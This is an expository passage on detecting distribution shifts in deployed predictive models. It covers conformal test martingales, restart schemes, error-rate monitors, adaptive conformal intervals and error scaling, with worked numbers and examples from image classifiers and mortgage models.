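CUSUM requires the distributions before and after the change, which a user of a complicated model seldom knows. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in 2003, need only a score for each observation, such as the size of the model's error. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes the construction, which converts each new score into a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are lower, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

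An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + (p − ½) each time, so a p-value of 0.9 turns $1 into $1.40 and a p-value of 0.2 turns $1 into $0.70. While nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches $20, and can check after every observation without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

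If the scores shift upwards by one standard deviation as soon as betting starts, and the method ranks them against a large set of old scores, the gambler's wealth grows by about 24% per observation and reaches $20 after about 14 observations. But a fair bet still loses money in a typical run. Before the change, the gambler's wealth shrinks by about 4.4% per observation, so after 1,000 such observations it takes more than 200 extra observations from the new regime to recover the losses. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard methods' delays can grow in proportion to the length of the period before the change.

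Ranking new scores among all earlier ones adds to the delay, because scores from the new regime gradually enter the comparison and start to look normal. A recent version avoids this by comparing every new score with a fixed reference set, but losses before the change still slow its detection. In simulations in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), this version's median delay for a shift of one standard deviation grew from 24 observations when the shift came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 observations.

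They solve this by dividing the starting dollar among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each observation and holds cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. That gambler's stake is small, but it grows exponentially once the bets start winning, so the detection delay increases only with the logarithm of the quiet period. After 4,000 quiet observations, the new method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a similar system of restarts and prove that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any method that caps the chance of ever giving a false alarm. Methods such as CUSUM, which cap only the frequency of false alarms, can avoid it, but they will eventually give a false alarm.

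Liu and colleagues also used a classifier's uncertainty as the score, which requires no outcomes. They fed their monitor the entropy of the classifier's predictions on 8,000 ordinary photographs, followed by photographs with the strongest corruptions available. The median delay was 51 photographs, compared with 245 for the earlier method. An uncertainty estimate can therefore give a prompt alarm when the change is severe and visible in the inputs.

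*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that a single p-value can only flag an outlier, while the gambler's wealth indicates whether the whole stream still follows the old regime. But the assumption of exchangeability is a serious restriction for time series. Raw traffic readings are not exchangeable even in an ordinary week, so a monitor that used them would raise an alarm at the first rush hour. The errors of a good one-step forecast are much closer to exchangeable, because the forecast has already removed the regular pattern.

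### Tracking the error rate

A conformal martingale can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore track only the quantity the user cares about, such as the share of wrong answers. Before deployment, they calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled cases. During deployment, they calculate a lower bound on the average error rate so far, which remains valid however often it is checked. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chose. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit however the data change, as long as the observations are independent.

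In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn across them, and digits moved or distorted by a simple geometric transformation. The tolerated increase in the error rate was 10 percentage points, and each test was run 50 times. Only the geometric transformation consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest of the three changes to a person.

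*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* measured how long such alarms take. At each step, the monitors received one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones, and the noise in the pictures slowly increased. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raised the alarm at about step 800. The paper's own method, which uses a second model's guesses for the unlabelled pictures, raised it at about step 760. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. The tests allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is fairly lenient.

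The paper also tested a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 530 with the older method and step 500 with the newer one. When GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses, the newer method's alarm came earlier, at step 450 on average.

Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for 1,000 cases and 30% of the time afterwards, the true average does not pass 15% until 333 cases after the change, and the monitor then needs more cases to confirm the increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to reduce this delay by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only a minimum average time before the first one. *Sequential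 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for detecting harmful changes, with a shorter average delay when the error rate rises more. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor several decision thresholds at once and marks those whose error rate has become too high, so a user may be able to switch to a safer threshold instead of stopping the model.

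### Intervals that widen after a miss

Instead of giving an alarm, a system can use its misses to correct its intervals. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does this with one line of arithmetic:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, and err_t is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The method uses past errors to set the next interval so that it should miss a share α_{t+1} of outcomes. With α = 10% and the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide.

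This rule guarantees the right coverage in the long run, whatever the data do. Because α_t can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1, the misses cannot keep running ahead of the target. For a 90% interval that starts at α_1 = 0.1, the average miss rate over T observations differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT) = 181/T

The gap is at most 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 observations, but after 100 the bound is above 100%, which is too loose to be informative. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction because it applies only to the average over the stream.

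The guarantee allows a cluster of misses just after a break, as long as there are enough good intervals elsewhere. Suppose the mean shifts by three standard deviations and the interval stays centred on the old mean, with only its width adjusting. Coverage drops to 9%. α_t falls from 0.1 to zero only after 20 more misses than the target rate allows, which takes about 30 observations. The intervals miss about 23 of those outcomes, but over 10,000 observations the 20 extra misses change average coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. A CUSUM would detect the same shift in one or two observations.

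A larger step speeds up recovery. With γ = 0.05, recovery takes only two extra misses, but three misses in a row, which sometimes happen by chance, make the interval infinite. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps where the data change more, but the user must choose the step before knowing how much the data will change.

One test of the method used daily share-price volatility. For Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, intervals with a fixed α lost much of their coverage, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90%. But the test measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time. Ten extra misses in a few weeks would lower that figure by only two points, which is within normal chance variation. The test therefore shows that the adaptive intervals recovered, but not how they performed in the first days after a change. The same rule had little effect on the traffic forecasts.

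### Scaling errors by the stated uncertainty

All these methods work better if they compare each error with its predicted standard deviation. An error of three points is surprising if the predicted standard deviation was one, but not if it was three. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation puts the errors on a common scale.

Suppose half of all days are calm, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3. The model's stated uncertainty correctly distinguishes them. The average outcome then shifts by 2. A CUSUM that treats all days alike uses the overall standard deviation, 2.24, so each day adds about 0.4 to the score and detection takes about 17 days. Dividing each error by the model's stated standard deviation for that day makes the shift two standard deviations on calm days and two-thirds of one on turbulent days.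 This raises the average contribution to 1.11 and cuts the delay to about six days. Scaling also prevents false alarms during clusters of turbulent days, because the model predicted the larger errors.

Gibbs and Candès found a similar benefit in their share-price data. When they divided each error by the model's predicted variance (its volatility forecast), coverage stayed near the 90% target. With raw errors, coverage swung much further from the target, even though the intervals still adapted after each miss. The model's uncertainty estimate already accounted for ordinary changes in volatility, so the update rule had less to correct.

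A more general version converts each outcome into its percentile in the model's forecast distribution. If one-step forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles are spread evenly, so a gambler can bet on them directly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) cites several such monitors, including one that also estimates when the change occurred. If the model was badly calibrated from the start, such a monitor will raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. Ranking the new percentiles against earlier ones avoids this.

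For yes-or-no outcomes, the stated probability serves the same purpose. Xu uses it to separate two kinds of change in the early repayment of US mortgages. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so a model's predictions may all be too low even though it still ranks the loans correctly. Xu's method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only which loans were repaid early. The key quantity is the slope relating the model's log-odds to the real ones. If the model gives one loan four times the odds of another, a slope of 1 means the real ratio is also four, and a slope of 0.5 means it is only two.

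Xu applied this to 20,000 Freddie Mac loans a month, with a model frozen in 2015 and monitoring from January 2016. The monitor for the overall level of repayments gave an alarm in January 2018, and the slope monitor signalled a fall in April 2018. In simulations with a constant slope, fewer than 2% of runs gave any alarm over the whole period of almost ten years, so the April alarm was probably real. A separate test of whether the slope had fallen below 0.646, Xu's limit for a serious loss, never gave an alarm. Nobody knows when the slope began to change, so the detection delay is unknown.

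Scaling can hide a regime change. If the model's intervals widen after a break, the scaled errors shrink, and an alarm based on them may not go off. In the earlier example of a ten-observation window, the interval was already 80% wider after five observations from the new regime. An operator should therefore monitor the width as well. If the width rises while the scaled errors stay normal, the stated uncertainty has adjusted to the change, but if the scaled errors grow while the width stays the same, it has not, as with US forecasters' inflation forecasts from 2020 to 2022.
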